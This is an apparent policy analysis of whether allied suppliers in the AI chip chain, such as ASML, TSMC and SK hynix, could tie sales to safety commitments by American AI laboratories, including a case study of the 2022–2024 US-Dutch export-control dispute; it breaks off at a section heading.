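# Could allied chip suppliers make safety a condition of selling to American AI developers?

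## Which allies supply the AI chip chain, and what a safety condition on supply would be

American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their AI models on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. American firms design most of these chips but have most of them made abroad. A Taiwanese company makes and packages the chips, South Korean companies supply most of their memory, and all these manufacturers depend on machines from the Netherlands and on materials and tools from Japan. All four governments are close partners of the United States, and each has legal authority over firms that American AI developers could not quickly replace.

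Under a safety condition, a government would use that authority to let its firm keep supplying only if the final user of the chips accepted stated safety commitments, such as letting outside experts test a model before release. The final user could be an AI laboratory or the cloud company whose data centres it rents. This would be a new use, because governments have so far used export controls on chips mainly to keep technology from rivals, above all China. Whether allies could use similar tools to change how American companies build AI depends first on what each ally sells, and to whom.

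### From a Dutch machine to an American laboratory

The supply chain for an AI accelerator begins in Veldhoven, where ASML builds lithography machines that project a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. The wafer is coated with photoresist, a film that hardens or softens where light strikes it. The factory washes away the soft film, etches the bare surface and repeats the process for each layer. Finer circuits need shorter wavelengths of light. ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines work at 193 nanometres, while its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips, work at 13.5 nanometres.

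ASML's monopoly on EUV machines rests on German and American suppliers with no ready replacement. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, describes how the machines work. A laser strikes 50,000 droplets of tin a second, hitting each one twice and heating it to 220,000 degrees Celsius so that it emits EUV light. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds this light source with the German laser-maker Trumpf. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, it has to travel through a vacuum, guided by mirrors that only Zeiss of Germany makes. ASML does have rivals in DUV machines, the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, as the Dutch institute Clingendael noted in *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025).

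The finished machine goes to a chip factory, most importantly one owned by TSMC of Taiwan. Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment and materials used there: Shin-Etsu and Sumco sell wafers, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo sell photoresist, and Tokyo Electron sells the machines that apply and develop it. Japan's strength lies in the number of such inputs it supplies. When Japan tightened its export rules in 2023, it announced licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each step of the chain and found that five firms hold 90% of the market for silicon wafers and five hold 70% of the market for chipmaking equipment. Both groups include Japanese and other firms, so these figures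 do not give Japan's own share.

TSMC is a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, the American firm that designs most AI accelerators, sends its designs to TSMC. TSMC makes the logic chips and then joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a step called advanced packaging. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea make most of that memory. Nvidia sells the packaged accelerator, often through a server assembler, to a hyperscaler such as Microsoft or Amazon, which rents computing time to the AI developer.

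Market trackers publish shares for most of these steps. *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) gives TrendForce's figure for foundries, and *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, iNews24, 2026) gives Counterpoint Research's figures for HBM. The last column below counts the sales between each supplier and the laboratory, leaving out server assemblers.

| Step | Supplier | Share and date | Source | Sales before the laboratory |
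|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100%, July 2026 | Akimitsu | 4 |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms, several of them outside Japan | 90%, 2025 | Akimitsu | 4 |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5%, second quarter 2026 | Focus Taiwan | 3 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90%, 2025 | Akimitsu | 3 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 50% and 33%, second quarter 2026 | 박 | 3 |
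| AI accelerators | Nvidia (United States) | 86%, 2025 | Akimitsu | 2 |
| Cloud computing | Three hyperscalers (United States) | 63%, 2025 | Akimitsu | 1 |

TSMC's 72.5% share covers contract chipmaking of every grade, including cheap chips for household electronics, so it understates the company's share of AI chip production. In June 2025, Clingendael put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips above 90%. Samsung, its nearest rival, had 5.9% of the whole contract market in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

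SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. Their combined share, which matters more to the government in Seoul than their ranking, rose from 79% to 83%. Micron, an American company, holds the remainder. Samsung told investors in late October 2026 that its HBM share had drawn level with its share of all DRAM, the broader class of working memory. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) puts Samsung's DRAM share at 38%.

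Of the four allies, Taiwan and South Korea sell the products closest to a finished accelerator, which are its packaged logic chips and its memory. Japanese silicon also ends up inside the accelerator, but Japan's wafer makers sell it as blank discs that a chipmaker must still turn into circuits. ASML's machines stay in the chipmaker's factory. Suppose the Dutch government wanted a laboratory in San Francisco to accept outside testing. The licence it controls covers the sale of a machine to TSMC. TSMC would have to promise to make AI chips only for designers who accept the condition, Nvidia would have to include it in its sales to hyperscalers, and the hyperscalers would have to include it in their contracts with laboratories. Any of these firms could refuse, and TSMC cannot know, when it makes a chip, which laboratory will eventually rent it. A condition on Japanese photoresist would have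 to pass through the same chain of firms. A condition set by Taiwan or South Korea would have to pass through one fewer sale, and fewer still where a hyperscaler designs its own accelerators, as Google does.

A chokepoint is a step with few suppliers that buyers cannot soon replace or work around, so a large market share alone does not make one. Dylan tests for a chokepoint by asking whether substitutes are scarce, whether new entrants face high barriers and whether engineers would struggle to find another way to get the same result. EUV lithography meets all three criteria. Canon has worked for years on stamping circuits onto wafers instead of printing them with light, but its stamps still wear out.

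A supplier of a small but essential input can do far more harm by refusing to sell than by raising its price. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics that when an input's price rises by 1%, the unit cost of the product rises by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If photoresist made up 2% of the cost of a chip, a 10% increase in its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.2%, but without photoresist the chip could not be made at all.

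### The forms a condition could take

An export ban is the least targeted measure. The government lists an item, refuses licences for it and holds out until the laboratories sign. CSIS calls these controls list-based, and most American allies can impose them on items outside the international control lists. But a ban also hurts many bystanders. High-performance computing, a category wider than AI, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. A Dutch ban on machines for TSMC would in time hurt phone makers, and Taiwan itself, over a dispute with a few American laboratories.

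A licence condition allows a sale on certain terms. South Korea might license HBM for Nvidia provided that Nvidia sold the resulting accelerators only to cloud companies whose AI customers had made the commitments. Existing controls offer two models. End-user controls restrict sales to named parties, and end-use controls restrict sales for named purposes. A licence condition is the most precise form of safety condition but also the most laborious, because someone has to check who is renting which chips in American data centres. It would also stretch allies' legal powers, because their end-use controls mostly cover only weapons of mass destruction and military uses.

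Withdrawing service would affect machines that a customer already owns. ASML stations engineers beside its machines, and some of their work, such as replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle, can be learned only by doing it. If the engineers left, output would suffer even if every machine on order still arrived. The size of the effect would depend on how many machines are installed and how long they can run without the engineers. The machine makers in the Netherlands and Japan have this option, but memory suppliers do not, because a memory stack needs no visiting engineer once it is inside an accelerator.

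A supplier could enforce a safety condition most quietly by moving customers who reject it down the queue. This works only in a shortage, such as the current one in memory. SK hynix said in early November 2026 that customers had asked for more than twice the HBM it can supply, according to 조's *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다* in the Korean outlet Newspim. A Counterpoint analyst quoted in 조's *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성* said memory buyers now care more about securing supply than about bargaining over price. Some buyers will get less than they want whatever the government does, so a supplier could favour compliant ones without publicly refusing anyone. But a sudden reordering might breach the long-term supply agreements that memory makers have signed. SK hynix also chooses among chip designers, not laboratories, so accepting the condition would not get a laboratory chips any sooner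 unless Nvidia passed the preference on.

### When a threat would work

Leverage is the ability to change another government's or firm's decision by threatening to withhold something it needs. Two inequalities show what it requires. The first describes the target, which yields if

p × D > C

Here p is the target's own estimate of the chance that the supplier will deny it the goods, D is what the target would lose if denied, and C is what it would lose by complying. If denial would cost a laboratory $10 billion and the commitments would cost it $500 million, the laboratory should give in once it thinks denial is more than 5% likely. A modest demand can therefore succeed even if the target thinks denial is unlikely. C grows, however, if the target expects a first concession to invite further demands, and it also depends on who the target is. For a laboratory, C is the expense and delay of extra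 testing. If Washington forbids the laboratory to sign, the American government becomes the target, and C then includes the political damage from letting foreign governments set rules for American companies.

A longer chain lowers p, because more firms have to enforce the condition. Suppose, for illustration, that the Dutch government wants a single laboratory cut off for refusing, and that TSMC, Nvidia and the hyperscaler would each enforce the term with a probability of 90%. Even if the government is certain to act, the chance that all three firms do so is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A Korean condition on memory would pass through only two firms, so the chance would be 81%. If one of the firms declined, the government could still punish that firm by stopping its supplies, but this would be a far larger step than the one it had threatened.

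The second inequality describes the government making the threat. Carrying it out brings some value V, such as slower development of systems the government considers dangerous, and costs it the lost sales S and whatever retaliation R the United States chooses. Backing down has a cost of its own, B, in lost reputation abroad and embarrassment at home. The government does better to go through with the threat if V − S − R is greater than −B, which is the same as

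V + B > S + R

A threat that meets this test is credible because the government would do better by carrying it out than by backing down. The two inequalities are linked by p. If the target knows that V + B is smaller than S + R, it will set p close to zero, and even a very large D will not change its behavior. A government can raise B by committing itself in public, but it suffers that larger loss if it has to back down.

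The choice of method affects both S and D. If Taiwan stopped all of TSMC's high-performance computing sales, it would put about $32 billion of revenue a quarter at risk, based on the company's third-quarter results and before counting any American response. Moving a buyer down the queue for HBM costs SK hynix almost nothing, because another customer is waiting for the same memory. S is then close to zero, which makes the threat easier to believe. D also shrinks, because the buyer can still turn to Samsung or Micron, unless Seoul gets Samsung to take part.

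Dylan reaches similar requirements from interviews with former American and Dutch officials. First, a middle power, meaning a state with real economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI, must control something the leading power cannot easily replace. Second, withholding it must harm the leading power more than it harms the middle power. Third, the middle power must be able to withstand escalation for long enough to matter. The first requirement concerns D and the third concerns R. The second is stricter than the inequalities, which do not compare D with S. A government with a very large V, because it greatly feared unsafe AI, might rationally accept a bigger loss than it inflicted. Whether any of the four governments fears it that much is a political question that can't be settled with market share data.

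People disagree over what the allies should do with these chokepoints. Some want governments to attach safety conditions to supply now, while American developers still depend on it. Others hold that a single ally cannot use its chokepoint against the United States, which can retaliate more severely than the ally can bear. A third group thinks allies should bargain for assured access to American models instead. Some who accept that one ally would fail alone propose that several suppliers impose the same condition together and share the harm from retaliation.

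## The case for attaching safety conditions now

The idea of regulating AI through ASML dates from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, the American columnist Matthew Yglesias (2022) asked why laboratories whose founders feared a catastrophe did not at least disconnect their computers from the internet, as the law requires for nuclear weapons systems. He answered that a laboratory that took on such a burden would make it more likely that a less careful competitor built the most powerful systems first. Companies in this position need a rule that binds all of them, but an American rule would not bind Chinese laboratories.

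ASML seemed to offer a way around the problem, because every maker of advanced chips needed its machines. A government could let the company sell only to chipmakers that accepted certain rules. Yglesias admitted that nobody had a convincing set of rules to propose. One idea was to build a remote off switch into the chips' firmware, the software that runs them at the lowest level. Another was to limit how many chips a buyer could link together, since developers train large models on many chips at once. He expected the downsides to be small: some lost business for one Dutch company, probably a concession to the Netherlands on some other economic question, and slightly more expensive AI.

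American officials were already pressing the Dutch to keep ASML's machines out of China, and Yglesias imagined Dutch and European regulators who cared what the United States thought and would get something in return. So R, the cost of American retaliation in the second inequality above, would have been close to zero. Later proposals use the same chokepoint on American companies without assuming that Washington agrees, so they have to account for R.

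### Four proposals, all aimed at ASML

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, gathered about 25 people in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025. They urged the Dutch government and ASML to stop supplying companies that develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In mid-2026, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten argued in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant for much broader limits on who may buy ASML's most advanced machines. Paul van Gerven (2026) wrote in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, a reply in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, that their main target was Terafab, a chip venture Elon Musk is planning. At the start of September, an op-ed reposted by Formosa Deportiva called on the EU to stop exporting the machines altogether.

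| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What they must accept | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yglesias, 2022 | Chipmakers that buy from ASML | Rules still to be written, perhaps off switches or limits on linking chips | Left open |
| PauseAI, 2025 | ASML's customers and their business customers | A moratorium on superintelligence, through binding agreements | An independent regulatory commission |
| Maheshwari and Barten, 2026 | Buyers of ASML's most advanced machines | Respect for the rule of law, and peaceful, democratically controlled, sustainable and safe AI | Van Gerven mentions nobody |
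| Op-ed in Formosa Deportiva, 2026 | Every foreign customer of ASML | No terms; sales simply stop | Export authorities |

All four would apply to the supplier furthest from the laboratories, so any terms would have to be passed on in every sale in between. PauseAI addresses this explicitly by requiring every customer to demand the same commitments from its own business customers.

Checking compliance would be harder than writing the contracts. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML’s Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn’t Give Europe Strategic Control*, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, told ASML executives that an EUV machine might have reached China. The company replied that it had never shipped one there and could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry. But telemetry from a machine in Taiwan cannot show which laboratory later rents the chips, or what it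 trains on them. PauseAI's commission would have to find that out inside data centres that are largely American, where it would have no right of entry unless the owners or American law gave it one. PauseAI adds that ASML has built remote shutdown into its machines. Using it to punish cheating would be severe and clumsy, because a stopped machine could not make chips for any of the factory's customers, including those that had complied.

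The demands also differ in size. A company founded to build the most powerful AI it can would lose much of its value under a moratorium, so it would give in only if it thought being denied chips was both very likely and very damaging. Maheshwari and Barten ask for less in one sense, since their standard allows development to continue. But a laboratory could not easily tell when it was under enough democratic control to pass. Unless somebody turned the standard into tests with a known pass mark, a company might reform and still lose its supply, which gives it less reason to reform.

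Their proposal would work best against its main target. Musk also controls an AI laboratory, so a condition on machines for his own factory could reach an AI developer without help from TSMC, Nvidia or a cloud company. A new factory has no older machines to fall back on, and in the present boom ASML could probably sell the withheld machines to someone else. However, the Dutch government would be delaying only Musk's future chip supply, and his laboratory could keep using chips from other factories.

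### A demand that laboratories have partly accepted

None of the four proposals asks AI companies to admit independent evaluators with the kind of access that employees have, though this would probably be the easiest commitment to get. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed it as a first step in an essay published on 12 September 2026, which urged AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Anthropic committed itself to admitting such evaluators immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both backed his call, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). Amodei thought regulation covering every American frontier company would work better than voluntary coordination, which he recommended in the meantime because laws take so long to pass. A supplier government could act on his proposal by making embedded evaluators the condition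 of supply.

This is the strongest case for acting now because it uses the chokepoint to solve a problem that the companies themselves describe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he feared the pressure of the race, which pushes teams to skip oversight steps. A company under that pressure may want a safeguard but be unwilling to adopt it alone.

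The first inequality shows how much a common condition could help. A laboratory's cost of complying, C, includes both the expense of the safeguard and the business it loses to rivals that do without it. Suppose, for illustration, that embedded evaluators cost a laboratory $200 million in expense and delay, and that adopting them alone would lose it another $2 billion. If being without chips would lose it $10 billion, it should comply only if it thinks the chance of denial is above 22%. If all its rivals face the same condition, the $2 billion loss disappears and the threshold falls to 2%. This is the mechanism Yglesias had in mind, and chip suppliers are well placed to use it because competing laboratories buy from the same few of them.

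For the same problem, he also suggested that American regulators promise not to bring antitrust cases against laboratories that agreed on a common safety code, which would need no foreign government. Amodei's second step, shared standards among laboratories in democratic countries, would need a similar promise if companies were worried about antitrust law. But a supplier could also bind laboratories that stayed out of such a code.

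The proposal also depends on how the American government reacts. President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated, and his adviser David Sacks told the laboratories that they were free to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary. An American company could therefore choose to admit evaluators. But his statement did not address an order from the Netherlands or South Korea, and a laboratory that welcomed the safeguard might still refuse to be seen accepting it from a foreign government.

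### The argument for a flat ban

The September op-ed argues that Europe should use ASML to close a chokepoint without bargaining first. It contends that AI companies will not restrain themselves and governments are unlikely to agree on a treaty, so unilateral action is the best hope. It also argues that Europe would gain relative to its rivals even if Washington retaliated, but must act before its advantage fades.

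The evidence that AI companies will restrain themselves is mixed. The op-ed mentions that Bill Gates would probably support a credible plan for slowing AI worldwide and that Anthropic had called for a "brake pedal" that summer. But worry alone has seldom led companies to hold back. Semafor observed that many senior people in AI were worried long before their companies had products to sell, and they went ahead anyway. Altman backed Amodei's call but has since stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. Anthropic, however, did agree to embedded evaluators without any supplier threatening it. So far companies have accepted inspection more readily than a lasting halt, so outside pressure looks necessary for a long pause but less clearly necessary for modest safeguards.

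The author thinks an AI treaty is unlikely because, as with nuclear weapons, each country races so that it will not be at the mercy of the winner. The official replies to Amodei are consistent with this view. Trump played down the danger, while China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly in response to Amodei's wish to keep restricting Chinese access to advanced chips. But the nuclear comparison is weak support for doubting a treaty, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms treaties despite fearing each other. It helped that each could count the other's missile silos from space, whereas satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show what its owner is training inside. If verification is the main obstacle to an AI treaty, stopping ASML's exports would give countries more time to work on verification but would not solve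 the problem.

The op-ed also argues that ASML can halt the race because, without its EUV machines, which cost about $400 million each, TSMC could not equip the new factories on which it plans to spend $265 billion. The industry would then lack chips for the $7 trillion of data centres it is due to build by 2030. On this view, Washington revealed its own weakness when it worked to keep the machines out of China.

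RCR Wireless' *ASML's warning for Europe* (2026) dismisses attempts to steer the flow of chips because no country has a stake in every layer of the supply chain. This is a better objection to a condition than to a ban. Sending chips only to responsible laboratories requires cooperation from every firm in the chain, but a monopolist can withhold new machines from everyone without controlling the other layers. The trouble with a ban is that the installed machines would keep printing chips. Developers would therefore keep adding computing power, though more slowly than they had planned, rather than running on the spot as the op-ed claims.

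It is also unclear whether the EU could give the order. The Dutch government decides what ASML may export, as the company's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, insisted in remarks about China reported in Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China*. The EU would therefore have to persuade the Dutch government.

A ban would also give the laboratories no safety conditions to accept, so none could end the shortage by becoming safer. The benefit would depend on what governments did with the time. The author hopes that regulators would catch up with the technology, legislators would update copyright and tax law, and societies would debate what they want from AI. A government that expected the others to waste that time would have little reason to accept the losses from a ban.

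The op-ed's most original claim is that Europe would benefit. At best, the chip industry would reorganise so that more of the important decisions fell under EU law. The op-ed calls this far-fetched and considers it more likely that Washington would block ASML's access to American suppliers. Even then, it argues, Europe would stop falling behind in models and computing power, because the leaders could no longer extend their lead.

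The value of a freeze depends on each party's position when it begins. According to Dubach's *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, the United States holds 74.5% of the measured performance of the world's AI chip clusters and the European Union holds 4.8%. A complete freeze would therefore fix the American advantage over the EU at 15.5 to 1.

A partial freeze could turn out worse for Europe. Suppose, using growth rates made up for illustration, that without a ban American computing power doubles in a year while Europe's grows by half. The ratio between them would widen from 15.5 to 20.7. If a ban held both to 30% growth, the ratio would stay at 15.5, the outcome hoped for in the op-ed. But if Washington responded by stopping sales of accelerators to Europe, American computing power would grow by 30% and Europe's not at all, and the ratio would reach 20.2. Europe would be almost as far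 behind as if it had done nothing, with a third less computing power of its own. Its relative gain therefore depends on how Washington retaliates, and the op-ed considers only an embargo on ASML's suppliers. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University, reports that American officials even brought their support for Ukraine into the 2023 talks over ASML's older machines.

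European governments would also have to sacrifice ASML, the continent's most valuable company, worth about €591 billion according to the Financial Times. A Berliner Zeitung headline quotes ASML complaining that it sells nothing at all in Europe. If that is even roughly true, an export ban would stop nearly all its new sales. The market reaction to Amodei's essay, which proposed only a slower pace, hints at the damage. European technology shares fell by around 2% when markets opened after the essay, and Eunews lists ASML among the worst hit.

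For now, ministers are protecting those sales. On 30 November 2026, EU trade ministers urged Washington not to pass the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would press allies to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment for China or face American controls themselves. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" (The Straits Times, *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*). A European ban aimed at American AI would break that rule. Such a ban is still possible, and France's trade minister said the EU would "have a response" if the bill hurt companies such as ASML. But he was talking about trade retaliation, and if the EU restricted ASML's exports for that reason, it would probably lift the restrictions once Congress dropped the bill.

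Johnny Ryan has argued in the Guardian for using chip supplies as leverage for a political purpose other than safety. A government that followed him could get what it wanted and resume supplies without any AI lab becoming safer. Mixing the two aims would weaken both, because Washington could not tell which concession would end the pressure.

The last step in the op-ed's argument concerns timing and draws on *Europe 2031*, a scenario by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues in which the EU waits too long to bargain with access to ASML and finds that the company matters less than it did. Every exported machine equips another factory abroad, and every year gives China and the United States more time to copy the technology. The op-ed compares this predicament to that of a nuclear state that feels pushed to launch its missiles because it fears losing them in a first strike.

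Nuclear strategists consider that predicament dangerous because it tempts governments to act rashly. It is also a poor guide here because using the leverage may destroy it sooner. Fouquet argues that restricting China too heavily breeds desperation and drives Chinese companies to develop their own technology faster. Huawei is already becoming an important player in Chinese DUV machines. The comment accompanying AInauten's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race*, a summary of the op-ed, similarly predicts that a European ban would hurt European industry first and speed up chip programmes in both China and the United States.

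ASML's leverage over its customers may not fade as steadily as the op-ed suggests, either. Each machine it delivers makes the buyer less dependent on the next delivery, but also adds to the equipment that the buyer relies on ASML's engineers to maintain. And even if the leverage is fading, that is a reason to act early only if acting early has a decent chance of working. If a threat has a 5% chance of success today and will have a 1% chance in five years, it may be better never to make it.

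A condition would give customers less reason than a ban would to spend billions on replacing ASML, as long as they could still buy its machines on acceptable terms. They would still have more reason than before, since a government that had set one condition could add others.

### Whether only international agreements can work

In his reply to Maheshwari and Barten, van Gerven calls their concerns justified. He writes that AI is advancing faster than governments can establish democratic oversight, and he is not sure they are willing to try. But he thinks only international agreements can meaningfully limit AI.

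Proponents can answer that his doubt about governments also weakens the case for his own remedy, since an international agreement needs many willing governments and a Dutch condition needs only one. They can also point out that governments have kept EUV machines out of China for years without a worldwide treaty. But Washington pushed for that restriction. It shows that the Netherlands can refuse a customer when the United States approves, and is only weak evidence that it could refuse American customers.

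A more promising answer is that supply conditions and treaties can support each other. PauseAI already combines them. It wants binding agreements that commit ASML's customers to a moratorium, and its supporters have marched for international regulation. The threat of losing machines could give Washington a reason to negotiate, and the supplier could promise in advance to drop its condition once a treaty came into force. The treaty would need a penalty for countries that broke it, and losing access to ASML would be a heavy one. A supply condition could then be a step towards van Gerven's goal, but only if the pressure made the United States more willing to sign rather than angrier.

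Van Gerven's position is strongest on China. A treaty could bind Chinese laboratories, but a condition on ASML's EUV sales cannot, because China does not receive the machines and so has no supply to lose. Yglesias wanted a rule that slowed everyone, and this one would mainly slow the United States and its partners. Amodei accepts a similar limit in his own proposal, which says that laboratories in democratic countries should slow down by no more than America's lead over China. By Dubach's figures, China has 14.1% of measured computing performance and the United States has about 5.3 times as much. That leaves room for some delay, though a lead in computing power is not the same as a lead in model capability. Embedded evaluators would use up little of the lead, but a moratorium or a flat ban could use up all of it unless China agreed to stop as well.

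## The case that a single ally cannot use its chokepoint against Washington

The proposals to regulate AI through ASML assume that the Dutch government could withhold machines from the makers of American AI chips and keep refusing when Washington objected. No Dutch government appears to have tried this. The nearest precedent is a dispute from 2022 to 2024, when Washington wanted ASML to stop selling DUV immersion machines to China and the Dutch were reluctant. Dylan studied this dispute to find out whether a chokepoint lets a middle power change a leading power's decisions.

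He chose ASML as a "most likely" case. If any company gives a middle power leverage, ASML should, so if the Dutch gained little from it, countries with weaker chokepoints should expect even less. He spent a few weeks on research and on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials who took part in the talks, then coded their answers. He has published only a preview of a forthcoming paper. It doesn't include the number of interviewees, so it is unclear how many people "many former US officials" refers to.

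### How the Dutch came to restrict immersion machines

Washington had already won a similar argument over EUV. The Dutch government licensed the sale of EUV machines to China in 2018, but after American lobbying it let the licence lapse in 2019 before ASML had shipped one, according to the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University. Immersion machines were a harder case because they were older and more widespread. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, took them off its list in 2014. Relisting them would have required every member's consent, including Russia's, as van Veen explains in *Small state influence in high stakes games* (2024), a Leiden master's thesis. The Dutch would therefore have to restrict the machines on their own authority.

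| Date | Government | Measure | ASML machines affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment | None |
| January 2023 | Both | Reach an unpublished deal on exports to China | Advanced immersion machines |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires export licences | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i |
| October 2023 | United States | Requires American licences for older machines going to advanced chip factories | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
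| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires Dutch licences for the same older machines | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Controls re-exports from third countries | Machines already outside the Netherlands |

Some officials called the January 2023 deal an "understanding" because the governments had not settled every detail. The governments probably kept it secret to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. The Dutch licence requirement took effect on 1 September 2023 (OSW, *The European front of the war over microchips*, 2023).

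The Dutch and American governments separated advanced machines from older ones by overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine aligns a new layer of circuitry with the one beneath it, where a lower figure is better. The Dutch rule of June 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. In October the Americans extended controls to those between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres, even though ASML made them in the Netherlands. Until then, Washington had claimed authority over a foreign machine only if American technology made up at least 25% of it, but for these machines it lowered the threshold to zero. When the Dutch adopted the 2.4-nanometre limit in September 2024, the American rule stopped applying and the Dutch government again decided on the licences.

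### Signs that the Dutch had leverage

Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said in November 2022 that Washington could not simply impose its controls, "because the Americans need us too". CSIS's analysis supports her claim. China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment alone, but with Dutch or Japanese help it might have recovered in a year or two. American firms would then have lost a large market to foreign competitors without slowing China much.

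Washington also restricted its own companies before it asked the Dutch to restrict theirs. The October 2022 controls put American toolmakers, above all Lam Research, at a disadvantage. Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, described the controls as a "down payment" that showed allies the United States had "skin in the game". They also addressed a Dutch complaint that American tools for depositing and etching thin layers were helping Chinese factories make up for their lack of EUV machines. The Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University says Washington included etching tools only after Dutch companies complained.

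Dutch ministers kept their own restrictions narrow. Van Veen followed their public statements through 2022 and 2023 and found that Prime Minister Mark Rutte repeatedly distinguished chips for refrigerators from chips with possible military uses. The resulting rule covered only the most advanced immersion machines and left maintenance of machines already in China to case-by-case permits.

Meanwhile, ASML's sales to China rose sharply. In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping the newly restricted machines through January 2024. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. *The Lithography Loophole* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that Chinese chipmakers are still exploiting access to immersion machines "at a massive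 scale".

Even the American extension of October 2023 helped the Dutch government in one way. Because Washington had imposed it, the Dutch could tell Beijing that they had no choice.

### Why the former officials were unimpressed

Dylan nevertheless concludes that ASML gave the Dutch little leverage. Washington would not have adopted the October 2022 controls, he argues, unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chip production, so they were not mainly a concession to the Dutch. CSIS adds that Washington also moved first because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could before controls arrived. The concession was still real, since Washington wanted Dutch support, but the Americans gave up less than it seems because they wanted most of these controls anyway.

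The delay between the January deal and the June rule is even weaker evidence, because the two governments had agreed the whole timetable in advance. The autumn shipments look more like defiance, but the Dutch government revoked licences for two of the restricted models in January 2024, soon after Washington learned of the sales. A former American official recalled that the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced".

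The Dutch government was surprised by the volume of sales, so the surge may reflect ASML's interests more than Dutch bargaining. Officials told Dylan that the company and the government joined calls and negotiated together. Yet Fortune (2023) reported that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in January 2023 that the company had no representatives at the talks between the two governments. He and the officials may have been describing different meetings. But one American official recalled that Wennink blamed his own government when the Americans complained about the shipments. A safety condition would require much closer cooperation, because ASML would have to refuse its best customers on the government's behalf. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj notes that Western governments have little practice in enlisting their leading companies for this kind of contest.

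The most important evidence is former American officials' explanation of why Washington did not use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) sooner. The rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and Washington could have used it from the beginning. One official called it a "pistol on the table". When Dylan asked why they had waited, officials mentioned a worry that allies would design American parts out of their products, but they mainly said that Biden wanted to persuade allies rather than coerce them. None of them named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason, and several wished they had pushed harder or sooner.

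The interviews with former officials are good evidence that owning a chokepoint does not by itself frighten Washington. They are much weaker evidence about how Washington would respond to an open threat, because the Dutch never threatened to retaliate. The officials have some reason to play down how much a small ally constrained them, but vanity probably does not explain their silence on Dutch retaliation, since they readily admitted other constraints, including the worry that foreign machines would stop using American parts.

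The Dutch also shared some of Washington's concerns, which gave them little reason to threaten it and made them more willing to concede. In October 2020 the Dutch defence ministry advised against selling advanced chipmaking technology to China because it could help modernise the Chinese military, although van Veen notes that American appeals influenced the advice. The legal article *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures* accepts that the Dutch acted at Washington's request but still counts their decision as a successful defence of European technology.

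People who agree on the chronology also disagree about how it ended. *Managing dual use technology in an era of great power competition*, a journal case study, treats the threat of the FDPR as the evident reason for Dutch decisions, but treats the September 2024 rule as proof that the Netherlands kept control over them. The Dutch did regain the right to judge each application, including requests to service machines in China, which Washington wanted them to refuse, but they did so by adopting the American threshold. They had much more influence over how the policy worked than over what it covered.

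### American power over the whole supply chain

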